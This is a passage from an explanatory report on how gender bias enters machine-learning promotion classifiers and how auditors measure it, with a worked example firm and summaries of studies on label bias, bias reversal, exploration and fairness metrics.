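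Managers who use chatbots to write performance reviews may be adding such signals to the records used to train promotion classifiers. However, the experiment didn't cover reviews, and the differences in wording shrank when the request detailed the person's education and experience. A manager who fully describes someone's year may get a more neutral text. Asking for gender neutrality did little to reduce the bias overall.

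### Biased ratings and missing women

Wording that plays down a woman's achievements reveals her gender and also makes her look less ready. The second effect would remain a problem even if the model could not work out who is a woman. Ratings can also make women look less ready. In the version of the example firm where the board promotes exactly the 400 men and 200 women with a high rating, a classifier given the rating would score these people 1 and everyone else 0, matching every recorded label.

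Deleting gender from that firm's table would change nothing, because gender doesn't help to predict promotion once the model has the rating. Removing proxies such as career breaks wouldn't help either. The firm would have to correct the ratings or stop using them, and if it stopped, the model would lose any real information they contain about readiness. At the retailer Benson and colleagues studied, the potential grades underrated women but still predicted later performance.

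The same dilemma arises with text. *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening* (2021) lists increasingly drastic ways to remove gender, from deleting names and words such as "waitress" to deleting hobbies and any other feature that predicts gender, and treats the loss of predictive performance as a trade-off to measure. In the recommendation letters, "leadership" was one of the words associated with men. Deleting it would remove a clue to gender, but also information that a promotion board has good reason to want.

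A shortage of women in the records can cause errors even if the board is fair. Suppose a board promotes 60% of ready people regardless of gender, but the records contain 500 ready men and only 10 ready women. By chance, the board will promote four or fewer of the 10 women about one time in six. In that case, a model that includes gender and fits the records closely would give every ready woman a score of 0.4 or less and recommend none of them. With 500 ready men, the chance of a similar accident is practically zero. Most training methods limit how closely a model fits such small groups, but they do this by pulling women's scores towards a pattern that comes mainly from men.

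Training a single model mostly on men's records is harmful if signs of readiness differ between men and women. Training minimises the total error, so if 95% of the records belong to men, a rule that works well for men and badly for women can still have the smallest total. Anderson and colleagues suggest training separate models in such cases, or relying more on human judgement if there are too few women to train one. They also warn that high accuracy within a small group can be misleading. In their example, a model is 100% accurate for non-binary employees only because the employer had never selected any.

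### When recommendations become training data

A firm that follows its model's recommendations will eventually train the next model on the results. De-Arteaga and colleagues show how this can widen a gender gap. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in their test data. The simple model, with names and pronouns available, correctly classified 54.5% of the female surgeons and 71% of the male ones, so women were only 11.6% of the surgeons it classified correctly. If a recruiter contacted only those people, and the next model's candidates all came from that pool, women's share would fall again. In simulations over ten rounds, whichever gender started out less common in an occupation became steadily rarer. The simulations let nobody new enter the occupation, so they probably overstate how fast this happens in real life.

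At the example firm, the change would be less visible. Suppose the firm promotes exactly the people whom the model with the proxy recommends, and the next round has 2,000 employees just like those in the last. The firm would promote every ready person with unbroken service and nobody who had taken a break. A model trained on the new records would give ready people a score of 1 if their service was unbroken and 0 if they had taken a break, where the old model gave 0.657 and 0.467. The ratio would still be 0.556, but lowering the threshold to 0.3 would no longer bring in the ready people who had taken a break. The board's preference for men would have become a strict rule against career breaks, and a regression that compared men and women with the same service history would find no gender gap.

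## Can a model be less biased than the decisions it learned from?

A model trained to predict human decisions usually reproduces their bias, a problem often called "bias in, bias out". But an employer can also train a model on what happened after the decision, such as how well people did in the new job, and that model may favour the group that the board held back. Even a model trained on biased decisions can sometimes improve on them if the people who made them were inconsistent enough.

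### A stricter bar for women

The argument about later outcomes comes from Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*. Applied to promotion, it starts from p, a candidate's chance of succeeding in the new job, as the board judges it from everything it can see. Some of this, such as the impression a candidate made in an interview, never enters the records. The board promotes a candidate if

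p ≥ c + τ × female

where "female" is 1 for women and 0 for men, c is the bar for men, and τ is the extra that the board demands of women. The board estimates p accurately, so its only fault is the double standard.

Suppose an analyst trains a model to predict success, using only the people the board promoted. The model's score for women with a given file is the average p of those who cleared the bar of c + τ. If the board raises τ, the women who had only just cleared the bar drop out, so the average among the rest goes up. Men's scores stay the same. The model therefore scores women higher when the board is more biased against them, an effect Rambachan and Roth call bias reversal.

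Suppose the ready employees at the example firm differ in their chance of success. Of the 500 ready men, 100 have a 90% chance, 100 have an 80% chance, and so on down to 50%. The 500 ready women have the same spread. The board promotes men with a chance of at least 60% and women with a chance of at least 80%, so it promotes 400 men and 200 women, as before. The promoted men succeed 75% of the time and the promoted women 85%.

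The scores below are for people who have passed the firm's internal course and are therefore ready. The models' inputs include each person's gender but not their individual chance of success.

| What the model predicts | Records used | Score for men | Score for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | Everyone ready | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Success after promotion | Only those promoted | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Promotion followed by success, with 0 for everyone else | Everyone ready | 0.60 | 0.34 |

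With 600 vacancies, the model that predicts success among those promoted would rank all 500 ready women first and leave 100 places for men, a selection-rate ratio of 5. Both of the other models would do the opposite, for a ratio of 0.2. Rambachan and Roth prove more generally that as the decision-maker's bias grows, the targets used by those two models make predictions less favourable to the disadvantaged group. Filling gaps in the data by counting everyone who was passed over as a failure brings the board's bias back in.

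A model that puts every woman above every man reverses the bias instead of removing it, because the ready men and women at the example firm have the same average chance of success, 70%. Any of the three models would also give the firm only about 420 successes from 600 promotions, compared with 470 for the biased board and 480 for a board with the same bar for everyone. The models do worse because they lack the board's information about individuals.

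Deleting gender doesn't necessarily prevent the reversal. If the table records career breaks, as it did for the gender-blind model with a proxy, a model that predicts success after promotion gives ready people a score of 0.82 if they have taken a break and 0.77 if they have not. The break now counts in a candidate's favour because most of the promoted people who took one are women who met the stricter standard. Rambachan and Roth note that the effect can go in either direction when the records identify a person's group imperfectly.

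Rambachan and Roth also ran a simulation with New York police records from 2008 to 2013. The outcome was whether a search found contraband, and bias meant searching Black pedestrians on weaker suspicion than white ones. They deleted some searches to imitate different degrees of bias and retrained their models each time. As the simulated bias grew, the model trained on search outcomes placed fewer Black pedestrians in the top half of predicted risk, while the models with the other two targets placed more there. This shows that the effect can appear in realistic data, but not that real decision-makers are biased in this way, because the simulation built in the double standard that the theory assumes.

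That assumption matters a great deal. Suppose that the example firm's board is bad at judging women, rather than stricter with them, and promotes 200 of the 500 ready women at random. The board's promotion totals would be the same, but these women would succeed 70% of the time, compared with 75% for the men, so a model trained on outcomes would now rank women below men. Rambachan and Roth warn that their conclusion may not hold if the discrimination comes from stereotypes or from less accurate judgements about one group. At the retailer described earlier, the outcome test gave only weak evidence of a stricter bar.

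### Learning from inconsistent decisions

*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) gives a different reason for optimism. In Cowgill's model, a recruiter chooses between two candidates and is biased towards the weaker one. Random influences, such as mood or the weather, sometimes lead the recruiter to choose the stronger one instead. These accidents work like small experiments that show how well the stronger kind of candidate does.

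Suppose one branch of the example firm fills 100 posts, each from a shortlist of one woman with a 60% chance of succeeding and one man with a 30% chance. The managers are biased and choose the woman for only 40 of the posts. The firm records a 1 for anyone who got the post and succeeded, and a 0 for everyone else on the shortlists. The records contain 24 successes among the 100 women and 18 among the 100 men.

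A model trained on these records scores women 0.24 and men 0.18, so it would choose the woman every time, for 60 successes instead of the managers' 42. But if the managers had chosen the woman for only 20 posts, the scores would be 0.12 for women and 0.24 for men. The model would then choose the man every time, for 30 successes. The biased managers would do better, with 36, because they chose the woman for some posts.

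In general, if managers choose the woman for a share q of the posts, and women and men succeed with probability p_w and p_m, the model prefers women when

q × p_w > (1 − q) × p_m

In this branch, q has to exceed one-third. The better the women are compared with the men, the less inconsistency the model needs. If the women and men are equally good, q has to exceed one-half, which managers who favour men never reach. So inconsistency can help women who are clearly better than the men chosen over them, but it can't close the gap when the two groups are equally good.

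This is compatible with the finding that the same target, with a 0 for everyone who wasn't selected, passes on bias. More bias lowers q and therefore women's scores, but the model still chooses the woman as long as q stays above one-third. Those zeros cause most of the problem. If the branch had recorded who got each post and trained the model only on those people, the success rates in the training data would have been 60% and 30% whether the managers chose 40 women or 20.

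The two optimistic arguments make opposite assumptions about what human judgement adds to the records. Bias reversal requires the board's private impressions to contain real information about who will succeed, whereas in Cowgill's model they are pure noise. The noise assumption probably fits promotion boards less well than recruiters, because boards often know the candidates. At the retailer, for example, managers' potential ratings predicted later performance. Cowgill also points out that experts tend to be more consistent than other people, which makes their decisions less useful to a model that learns from inconsistency. A board that discusses all its candidates together once a year may be too consistent for a model to learn much this way.

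### A field experiment in hiring

Cowgill tested a model of this kind in hiring, rather than promotion, at a large company recruiting software engineers. The company trained the model on four years of résumés to predict which applicants would receive a job offer. The company treated applicants who never got an interview as failures, so the training data could easily have passed on the screeners' biases.

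The model then scored about 40,000 new applicants and flagged the roughly 800 with at least a 10% estimated chance of an offer. Half of these people, chosen at random, automatically got an interview, while the company's human screeners decided whether to interview the other half. Neither the interviewers nor the applicants knew about the experiment.

The screeners interviewed about half of the flagged applicants anyway, and the automatic interviews raised that share by 30 percentage points. Dividing the resulting increase in job offers by the increase in interviews gives a pass rate of 37% for people whom the model chose and the screeners would have rejected. These people were 14% more likely to pass than applicants whom both the model and the screeners favoured. They accepted 87% of the offers they received, and those who joined wrote and deleted more code per day than their colleagues.

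This is good evidence that a model trained on flawed human decisions can find strong candidates whom people overlook, but the evidence about gender is much weaker. Cowgill lists women among the groups that gained, along with racial minorities, graduates of less prestigious universities and people without a referral. But the sections of the 2020 draft meant to cover differences between groups and the role of noise contain only headings, so the draft doesn't establish how much women gained or whether inconsistent screening was the reason. The experiment also provides little evidence about the 98% of applicants whom the model didn't flag.

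### What success in the old job predicts

An employer that wants to train a model on performance after promotion has that data only for the people it promoted. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. The employer could instead train the model on performance in the current job, which is available for everyone, but this may be a poor guide to performance in the next job.

The Peter principle is the idea that organisations promote people for being good at their current job, even when others would do the next job better. *Promotions and the Peter Principle* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2019), by the same economists as the retailer study, examined this using data on 38,843 sales workers at 131 American firms, 1,553 of whom became managers.

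Workers who sold twice as much as otherwise similar colleagues were 32% more likely to be promoted in a given month. To judge the new managers, Benson and colleagues compared the same subordinates' sales before and after they changed managers. Managers who had sold twice as much before promotion lowered each subordinate's sales by about 6%, although this estimate is only just distinguishable from zero.

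Comparing people who got promoted can mislead, because weak sellers who become managers may be exceptional in other ways. Benson and colleagues therefore compared people who only just got promoted, using a method similar to the one in the retailer study to identify them. In this group, too, the stronger sellers made worse managers. The researchers estimated that a policy aimed only at choosing good managers would have raised managers' average quality by 30%. Firms may still have good reason to promote their best sellers, since the prospect of promotion encourages everyone to sell more.

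The data did not include gender, so the study can't show whether rewarding current performance helps or hurts women. The effect probably varies between firms, though a model trained on the retailer's performance grades would have favoured women. Either way, a model trained to find the best salespeople would be predicting the wrong thing for a board that needs managers.

### Promoting some people in order to learn

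The direct way to fill in missing outcomes is exploration, which means selecting some people partly to find out how they turn out. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, simulated this with 88,666 applications for professional jobs at a large American company. They compared the company's recruiters with two models, both trained on applicants who had been interviewed, to predict who would end up being hired. One model chose the applicants with the best predicted chance. The exploring model used

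score = predicted chance + 1.96 × uncertainty

where the uncertainty is greater for applicants whose files are unlike those in the training data. Both models learned from new outcomes as they went along.

| | Women's share of interviews | Interviewed applicants hired |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 34% | 10% |
| Ordinary model | 41% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 38% | 27% |

Exploration didn't help women here, probably because a third of applicants were women and the models already had plenty of data about them. But it raised Black and Hispanic applicants' share of interviews to 24.3%, compared with 4.2% under the ordinary model and 9.4% under the recruiters. Exploration might also help women in grades or professions where very few of them have been promoted.

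The hiring rates for the two models are estimates, based on similar applicants whom the recruiters did interview. Li and colleagues checked whether recruiters had been using useful information that was missing from the data. The company had assigned applicants to strict or lenient screeners at random, and the applicants chosen by strict screeners did no better in interviews than those chosen by lenient ones. This supports the estimates and suggests that bias reversal doesn't explain why the ordinary model chose more women, because reversal requires the recruiters to have had useful private information.

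For promotion, the simplest form of exploration is a lottery for a few posts. Suppose the example firm's board gives up the 80 promotions it is least sure of, all of which would have gone to men with a 60% chance of success. The firm fills those posts by lottery among the 480 ready people who are left, so each has a one-in-six chance. On average, the lottery picks 30 men and 50 women, and about 46 of the 80 succeed, about two fewer than the 48 expected from the board's own choices. The loss is this small only because the board was passing over good women. With a fair board, the lottery would produce about 10 fewer successes than the board's choices.

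The firm can now correct its estimates by counting each lottery winner six times. About 30 of the 50 women who won the lottery succeed, which represents 180 successes among the 300 women in it. Adding the 170 successes among the 200 women the board chose gives 350 out of 500, or 70%, the true success rate. The same calculation gives 70% for men, so a model trained on these weighted records would no longer favour either gender.

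A smaller lottery would give much less reliable results. If the firm drew only eight people, each would count 60 times, and a single woman's success or failure would move the estimate for women by 12 percentage points. Rateike, Majumdar and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Throw It Away!*, warn that this kind of weighting can make a model unstable, giving the same person very different decisions at different times. They propose also using the files of people who were turned down, which contain useful information even without an outcome. Their method assumes that merit is equally distributed between groups, which an employer may not be able to verify.

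Real lotteries would also do more harm than the example suggests. No employer knows exactly who is ready, so some winners would be people who should not have been promoted. A failed interview wastes a few hours, but a bad manager can harm a whole team for a year or more before the firm has a reliable result, and demoting someone is hard. Temporary acting roles might be a less harmful way to learn, provided the same managers don't choose who gets them.

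### When the outcomes are biased too

A model trained on outcomes can be no fairer than the employer's measure of them. Rambachan and Roth assume that this measure is unbiased, and a small bias can overturn their result. At the example firm, 170 of the 200 women promoted under the stricter bar succeed. If their evaluators failed to credit 20 of those successes, the women's score would fall from 0.85 to 0.75, the same as the men's. With any more bias, the model would rank women below men, even though the women had done better.

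Inconsistent selection can't make up for severely biased grading either. Cowgill shows that once grading bias passes a certain point, no amount of noise in the original choices allows the model to reduce the bias. In the branch with shortlists of two, that point comes when evaluators credit only half of the women's successes. A lottery has the same weakness, because it would produce outcomes for more women but the same people would grade them.

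Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their study, where success meant that the company's managers chose to hire the applicant. Performance reviews have the same problem. The sales figures in the Peter principle study are much better because they don't depend on a superior's opinion, though few jobs produce such figures. Comparing the same subordinates under different managers also avoids penalising a manager who was given a weak team.

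## How is gender bias measured in a trained promotion classifier?

Auditors measure gender bias in a promotion classifier by comparing its results for men and women. The simplest measures need only the model's recommendations. Most others compare the recommendations, or the scores behind them, with the recorded labels, and so treat the board's past decisions as correct.

The three models for the example firm show how much the choice of measure matters. The gender model recommends all 500 ready men and no women. The proxy model, which uses unbroken service, recommends 450 ready men and 250 ready women. The proxy-free model recommends all 1,000 ready people. In the formulas below, R = 1 means the model recommends a person, Y = 1 means the board promoted them, and S is their score. The vertical bar means "among", so P(R = 1 | women) is the share of women the model recommends.

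### Selection rates and the four-fifths benchmark

Auditors can compare selection rates by division or by subtraction:

selection-rate ratio = P(R = 1 | women) / P(R = 1 | men)

selection-rate difference = P(R = 1 | men) − P(R = 1 | women)

The example firm's board promoted 40% of men and 20% of women, and the proxy model recommends 45% and 25%. The difference is 20 percentage points in both cases, but the ratio of the women's rate to the men's rises from 0.5 to 0.556. When promotions are rare, the difference is small whatever the ratio. If a firm promotes 2% of men and 1% of women, the difference is only one point, although men are twice as likely to be promoted.

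The four-fifths benchmark, from American guidelines on employee selection, treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, note that the benchmark is one-sided, so a model that favours women can't fail it. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, describe it as a limit of 20% on the difference in acceptance rates, which is misleading if it means percentage points, because rates of 10% and 5% differ by only five points but have a ratio of 0.5. The 0.8 cut-off is a convention, and the retailer's ratio of 0.87 passes even though its managers seem to have underrated women's potential.

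Selection rates don't show whether a model picks the right people. If a model recommended 300 ready men and 300 unready women at the example firm, its ratio would be 1. Makhlouf and colleagues warn that a prejudiced employer could do this on purpose to give women a bad track record. A model that makes no mistakes can also have a low ratio, as it would at the firm described earlier where 500 men but 250 women are ready.

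Selection rates don't depend on the recorded labels, and Makhlouf and colleagues recommend comparing them when the labels are untrustworthy. The comparison makes sense if men and women are equally likely to be ready for promotion, as at the example firm, but a real employer usually can't check that. A common compromise is to compare only men and women with the same experience or ratings, but this hides any bias in the ratings.

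### True positive rates and equalized odds

The true positive rate gap compares the men and women whom the board promoted:

true positive rate gap = P(R = 1 | promoted men) − P(R = 1 | promoted women)

At the example firm, 360 of the 400 promoted men had unbroken service, so the proxy model's true positive rate for men is 0.9. Of the 200 promoted women, 100 had unbroken service, so the rate for women is 0.5 and the gap is 0.4. Hardt and colleagues call a gap of zero "equal opportunity" and mention promotion as an outcome it suits. Makhlouf and colleagues recommend it for hiring, where the main unfairness is overlooking qualified people.

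The gap in true positive rates between men and women leaves out everyone the board passed over. In an extreme example from Makhlouf and colleagues, an employer hires half of the qualified men, half of the qualified women and 94 unqualified men. The gap is zero because both true positive rates are 50%.

Equalized odds, also from Hardt and colleagues, is a stricter condition that deals with this. It requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. The false positive rate is the share of people with a label of 0 whom the model recommends:

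false positive rate = P(R = 1 | Y = 0)

The proxy-free model fails this test because it recommends 100 of the 600 men whom the board passed over (17%) and 300 of the 800 women (37.5%). All 400 of these people were ready, so the mistakes were the board's, even though the gap looks like favouritism towards women. Hardt and colleagues count it as an advantage that a perfectly accurate model always passes, but when the labels are biased, a model that perfectly copies the biased board's decisions also passes.

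Equalized odds can also allow a large gap between men's and women's selection rates when the labels are correct. Makhlouf and colleagues imagine 20 male applicants, 16 of them qualified, and 20 female applicants, two of them qualified. An employer can meet the condition by hiring eight men and one woman, all qualified, because that is half the qualified applicants in each group. Whether this is a fault depends on whether the employer should make up for unequal chances earlier in people's careers.

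### Calibration

Calibration by group means that a score corresponds to the same promotion rate for men and women:

P(Y = 1 | women with score s) = P(Y = 1 | men with score s) = s

The gender model gives ready men 0.8 and ready women 0.4, exactly the shares of each that the board promoted, so it is perfectly calibrated. The proxy-free model gives both groups 0.6 and is badly calibrated. The gender model therefore does better on calibration, even though it recommends no women. *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (Kallus and Zhou, 2019) cites earlier work showing that ordinary training produces calibration by group as a by-product, so requiring it does little to constrain a model.

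A calibrated score can also be crude. If a classifier gave every man at the example firm a score of 0.4 and every woman 0.2, the scores would be perfectly calibrated even though they depended only on gender.

Predictive parity applies the same idea to recommendations instead of scores. It requires that, among the people the model recommends, the board promoted the same share of men as of women. For the proxy model, the board promoted 80% of the recommended men and 40% of the recommended women. An auditor who trusted the records would conclude that the model was recommending weak female candidates, although every woman it recommended was ready for promotion.

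### Area under the ROC curve

A ROC curve shows how the true positive rate rises with the false positive rate as the threshold falls. The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well a model ranks people. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen promoted person scores higher than a randomly chosen person the board passed over, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 1 means the ranking is perfect, and 0.5 means it is no better than guessing.

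Auditors often compute AUC separately for men and women. At the example firm, all three models have an AUC of 0.92 for men and 0.81 for women, even though their selection-rate ratios are 0, 0.556 and 1. AUC by group compares men only with men and women only with women, so lowering every ready woman's score from 0.6 to 0.4 doesn't change either AUC.

Kallus and Zhou propose comparing rankings across groups. For promotion, an auditor would compute the chance that a promoted woman outranks a passed-over man, and the chance that a promoted man outranks a passed-over woman. In one of their tests, which used heart-disease risk scores, the AUC was 0.768 for both sexes. But men who developed the disease outranked women who didn't 79.5% of the time, while women who developed it outranked men who didn't only 73.7% of the time.

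For the gender model, a promoted woman outranks a passed-over man with probability 0.83, while a promoted man always outranks a passed-over woman, so the comparison detects the bias against women. For the proxy-free model, the same two probabilities are 0.92 and 0.81, which wrongly suggests a bias against men.

Better labels wouldn't entirely solve the problem. Even if the auditor knew who was ready, the gender model would score a perfect 1 on both comparisons, because every ready woman outranks every unready man. Neither score compares ready women with ready men, which is what matters when there are more ready people than posts.

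### Why the measures conflict

When recorded promotion rates differ, no model can satisfy all these measures at once. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows why with an equation that holds for any set of yes-or-no predictions:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

FPR and TPR are the false and true positive rates, p is the share of the group whom the board promoted, and PPV is the share of recommended people whom the board promoted. At the example firm, p is 0.4 for men and 0.2 for women. If a model had a PPV of 0.8 and a TPR of 0.9 for both groups, its FPR would have to be 0.15 for men and 0.056 for women, so it could not meet equalized odds.

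This conflict was behind a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. ProPublica found that it wrongly marked Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Its maker replied that high-risk defendants of both races were about equally likely to reoffend. Both were right, because the recorded reoffending rates differed between the groups, at 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white ones.

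Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores. They consider three conditions, which are calibration within each group, equal average scores across groups for people with a positive label, and equal average scores across groups for people with a negative label. All three can hold only if the groups have the same rate of positive labels or the model predicts perfectly. If the conditions hold approximately, so must one of these exceptions. Perfect prediction doesn't equalize selection rates, because a model that predicted every decision by the example firm's board would have a selection-rate ratio of 0.5.

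*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) requires calibration only of the scores and equal error rates only of the yes-or-no recommendations. This can make the two requirements compatible, but it doesn't correct any bias in the labels.

At the example firm, the measures conflict only because the labels are biased. Half of the men and half of the women are ready, so recommendations that matched readiness exactly would have equal selection rates, equal error rates and predictive parity. At the firm where only 250 women are ready, the measures would conflict even if the labels were perfect. Two of the measures disagreed for a model trained on Italian academic records. An employer that sees such a disagreement can't tell from it alone whether the cause is label bias or a difference in readiness.

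### When the records are wrong

The earlier comparison of the three models showed that the one whose predictions best match the promotion records is the least accurate about readiness. This table adds each model's true and false positive rates, with men first and women second.

| | Gender model | Proxy model | Proxy-free model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against records | 85% | 81% | 80% |
| Accuracy against readiness | 75% | 85% | 100% |
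| True positive rates against records | 100%, 0% | 90%, 50% | 100%, 100% |
| True positive rates against readiness | 100%, 0% | 90%, 50% | 100%, 100% |
| False positive rates against records | 17%, 0% | 15%, 19% | 17%, 37.5% |
| False positive rates against readiness | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |

An employer that replaced the gender model with the proxy-free model would seem to lose five points of accuracy in return for fairness, but its accuracy measured against readiness would rise by 25 points. *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) describes accuracy as a measure of "label alignment", meaning agreement with the known label, which may be wrong. Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024), in *How to be fair?*, go further and call the trade-off between fairness and accuracy false when both are measured on biased data.

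In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) trained models on people's guesses about how 856 students would do at school, using various methods for reducing bias. The dataset also records how the students actually did. Fairer models were less accurate when measured against the guesses, but more accurate when measured against the real outcomes. The dataset is small and has nothing to do with promotion, but few datasets include both guesses and real outcomes.

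Fairness can sometimes reduce accuracy. Suppose the firm with 500 ready men and 250 ready women insisted on recommending 375 of each. It would leave out 125 ready men and recommend 125 unready women, so even with perfect information about readiness, its accuracy would fall from 100% to 87.5%. Favier and colleagues also warn that equalising the numbers isn't enough to undo label bias, because the correction has to apply to the right people.

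The true positive rates in the table are the same against both sets of labels because the example firm's board promotes only ready people, and whether it passes over a ready woman does not depend on her career breaks. The women it promotes are therefore a representative sample of the ready women. Favier and colleagues similarly assume in their theory of label bias that the chance of a wrong label depends only on a person's group and true label.

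Real boards may well violate this assumption. In the version of the firm where the board follows biased ratings, a model that uses those ratings has a true positive rate of 100% for both men and women when measured against the board's records. Measured against readiness, the rate is 80% for men and 40% for women. The records hide this gap because the model has learned the pattern behind the board's mistakes.

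*Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) calls the use of flawed labels in an audit the "biased ruler" effect. The paper is about software that outlines parts of medical images, where researchers can compare rough labels with careful ones. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) shows the effect in photographs of faces. When the researchers raised the level of label bias from 50% to 75%, the performance gap between groups seemed to shrink from 11.4% to 10.0%, but measured against clean labels it grew from 5.5% to 17.0%. *Evaluating Fairness Metrics in the Presence of Dataset Bias* (2018) found in one of its two experiments that most fairness measures barely responded to label bias.

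Sengamedu and Pham (2023), of Amazon's People Experience and Technology group, point out in *FAIRLABEL* that fairness measures assume unbiased labels. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) observes that papers often acknowledge possible label bias but rarely measure it. An employer could measure it on a small scale by asking outside assessors to judge a random sample of old files with the names removed, then recomputing the fairness measures against their judgements. Biased ratings in the files could still mislead the assessors.

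The strength of the proxies is easier to measure because it doesn't depend on the labels. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) measure it by the AUC of a separate model trained to predict group membership from the other features. At the example firm, unbroken service predicts gender with an AUC of 0.70. They also injected different kinds of bias into the training data for seven datasets, none about promotion, and tested the models on unaltered data. Label bias combined with proxies could do far more harm than a shortage of records from the disadvantaged group. An employer that finds strong proxies in its data therefore has good reason to worry about its labels, even if the data includes plenty of women.

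### Small numbers

Many employers promote too few people to measure bias precisely. Suppose that a firm has 1,000 eligible men and 1,000 eligible women, and that its model recommends 126 men and 110 women, close to the retailer's promotion rates. The ratio is 0.87. To get an approximate 95% confidence interval, an analyst first computes the standard error of the ratio's logarithm:

√(1/110 − 1/1,000 + 1/126 − 1/1,000) = 0.123

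Dividing and multiplying the ratio by e^(1.96 × 0.123), or 1.27, gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.69 to 1.11. The firm can't tell whether its model would fail the four-fifths benchmark in the long run, or even whether it favours men.

True positive rates are even less certain, because they use only the people the board promoted. Suppose a firm a tenth the size of the example firm tests the proxy model on a fifth of its records. Those records include 20 women, four of whom the board promoted. If the model recommends two of the four, its true positive rate for women is 50%, with a 95% interval from about 7% to 93%.

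Pooling several years of records helps, but less than you would expect from the number of rows, because the same people appear in round after round. A firm this small would probably learn more by reading the files of the women its model ranks low.

### A fixed number of posts

When an employer fills a fixed number of posts from the top of the ranking, a ratio computed at a threshold of 0.5 may have little to do with its decisions. A ratio computed for the number of posts the employer expects to fill is more useful. The table shows this ratio for the example firm, with ties broken by lottery.

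| Posts | Gender model | Proxy model | Proxy-free model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 0.56 | 1 |
| 600 | 0.2 | 0.56 | 1 |
| 900 | 0.8 | 0.86 | 1 |

With 900 posts, the gender model just reaches the four-fifths benchmark because almost every ready person gets a post, even though it still ranks every ready man above every ready woman. An employer that tested the model in a year of rapid growth could find that it falls far short of the benchmark in a year with few vacancies.

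Makhlouf and colleagues recommend measures that don't depend on any one threshold, such as calibration, when the threshold moves from year to year. This is poor advice for promotion if the labels are biased, because the gender model is perfectly calibrated. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold either, but it covers the whole ranking, including people ranked far too low to be promoted. Checking the top of the list for several plausible numbers of posts avoids both problems.

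### Changing only the gender field

Another test is to change a person's recorded gender, leave everything else the same, and check whether the score changes. This requires no labels and no access to the model's internals. Makhlouf and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers changed the gender in Google's ad settings and found that male profiles received many more ads for high-paying jobs.

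The gender model fails such a test, since changing a ready woman's gender to male raises her score from 0.4 to 0.8. The proxy model passes because it has no gender field to change. Its selection-rate ratio is still 0.556, so a pass shows only that the model doesn't use gender directly.

In a more ambitious version, known as counterfactual fairness, the auditor estimates what the whole file would have looked like if the person had been a man. At the example firm, 250 ready women have taken a career break. If women had taken breaks as rarely as men, 200 of them would have had unbroken service, and the proxy model would have recommended them. This version detects the proxy, but it depends on assumptions about why men and women have different careers. The auditor also has to decide which differences should count. If a career break had left someone without training that the new job requires, the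 auditor might reasonably leave the break in the file.

Failing the simple test, in which only the gender field is changed, doesn't prove that a model is unfair either. Suppose managers underrate women and a model adds just enough to women's scores to correct for this. Changing the gender field would change the score, even though the model treats men and women who are equally ready for promotion alike. Whether an employer may lawfully use such a model is a separate question.

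### Age and race

An average for all women can hide large differences among them. Suppose that half of the example firm's 1,000 women are under 40, and that the board promotes 160 of these 500 women, 40 of the 500 older women, and 40% of the men in each age group. The selection-rate ratio is then 0.8 for the younger women and 0.2 for the older women, but 0.5 for women overall.

Defrance and colleagues used American census data to show how much the choice of groups can matter. They took an ordinary model that predicted whether people had public health insurance, and measured the difference between the overall average score and the average for the group furthest from it. The difference was 4.6% when they divided everyone into two groups, 17% when they considered sex, age and race one at a time, and 48% when they considered combinations of the three.

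Part of this increase is inevitable, because the most extreme of many small groups will always be further from the average than the most extreme of a few large ones. Small groups also produce extreme results by chance. The Italian software engineering data had only 18 women, so splitting them by age would leave too few in each group to measure bias reliably. An employer can reduce the risk of false alarms by choosing a few combinations in advance and checking whether the same gap appears across several years of data.

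### Missing gender data

Most employers record their employees' gender, but an outside auditor may receive files without it. The auditor can estimate gender from first names, a practice called imputation. Errors in these estimates usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose the estimates are right for 90% of men and 90% of women at the example firm. The group classified as women then contains 900 women and 100 men, and the board promoted 22% of them, compared with 38% of the group classified as men. The ratio of the two rates appears to be 0.58 instead of 0.5.

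In *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, Dong and Wang (2026) advise auditors to use the predicted probabilities instead of assigning each person to a category, and to report results only for whole groups. In this example, the promotion rate is 38% among people with a 10% chance of being a woman and 22% among those with a 90% chance. Extending the straight line through these two points gives 40% at a probability of 0 and 20% at a probability of 1, which are the true rates for men and women. This works only if the probabilities are accurate and if, among people of the same gender, those with typical and untypical names have the same chance of promotion. Weighting each person by the probability would give a ratio of 0.65 here, which is further from the true ratio of 0.5 than the result of assigning categories.

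Dong and Wang argue that predicting anyone's gender is always harmful to some degree, because it overrides people's own account of their gender and misclassifies many transgender and nonbinary people. They would allow it only where an audit brings benefits that no other reasonable method can achieve, and they prefer self-reported data. An employer could meet this standard by giving the auditor self-reported gender under a confidentiality agreement. Predicting gender from names also can't reveal whether a model is biased against nonbinary employees, because it classifies people by how common their names are among men and women.

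## What have models trained on academic and company promotion records shown?

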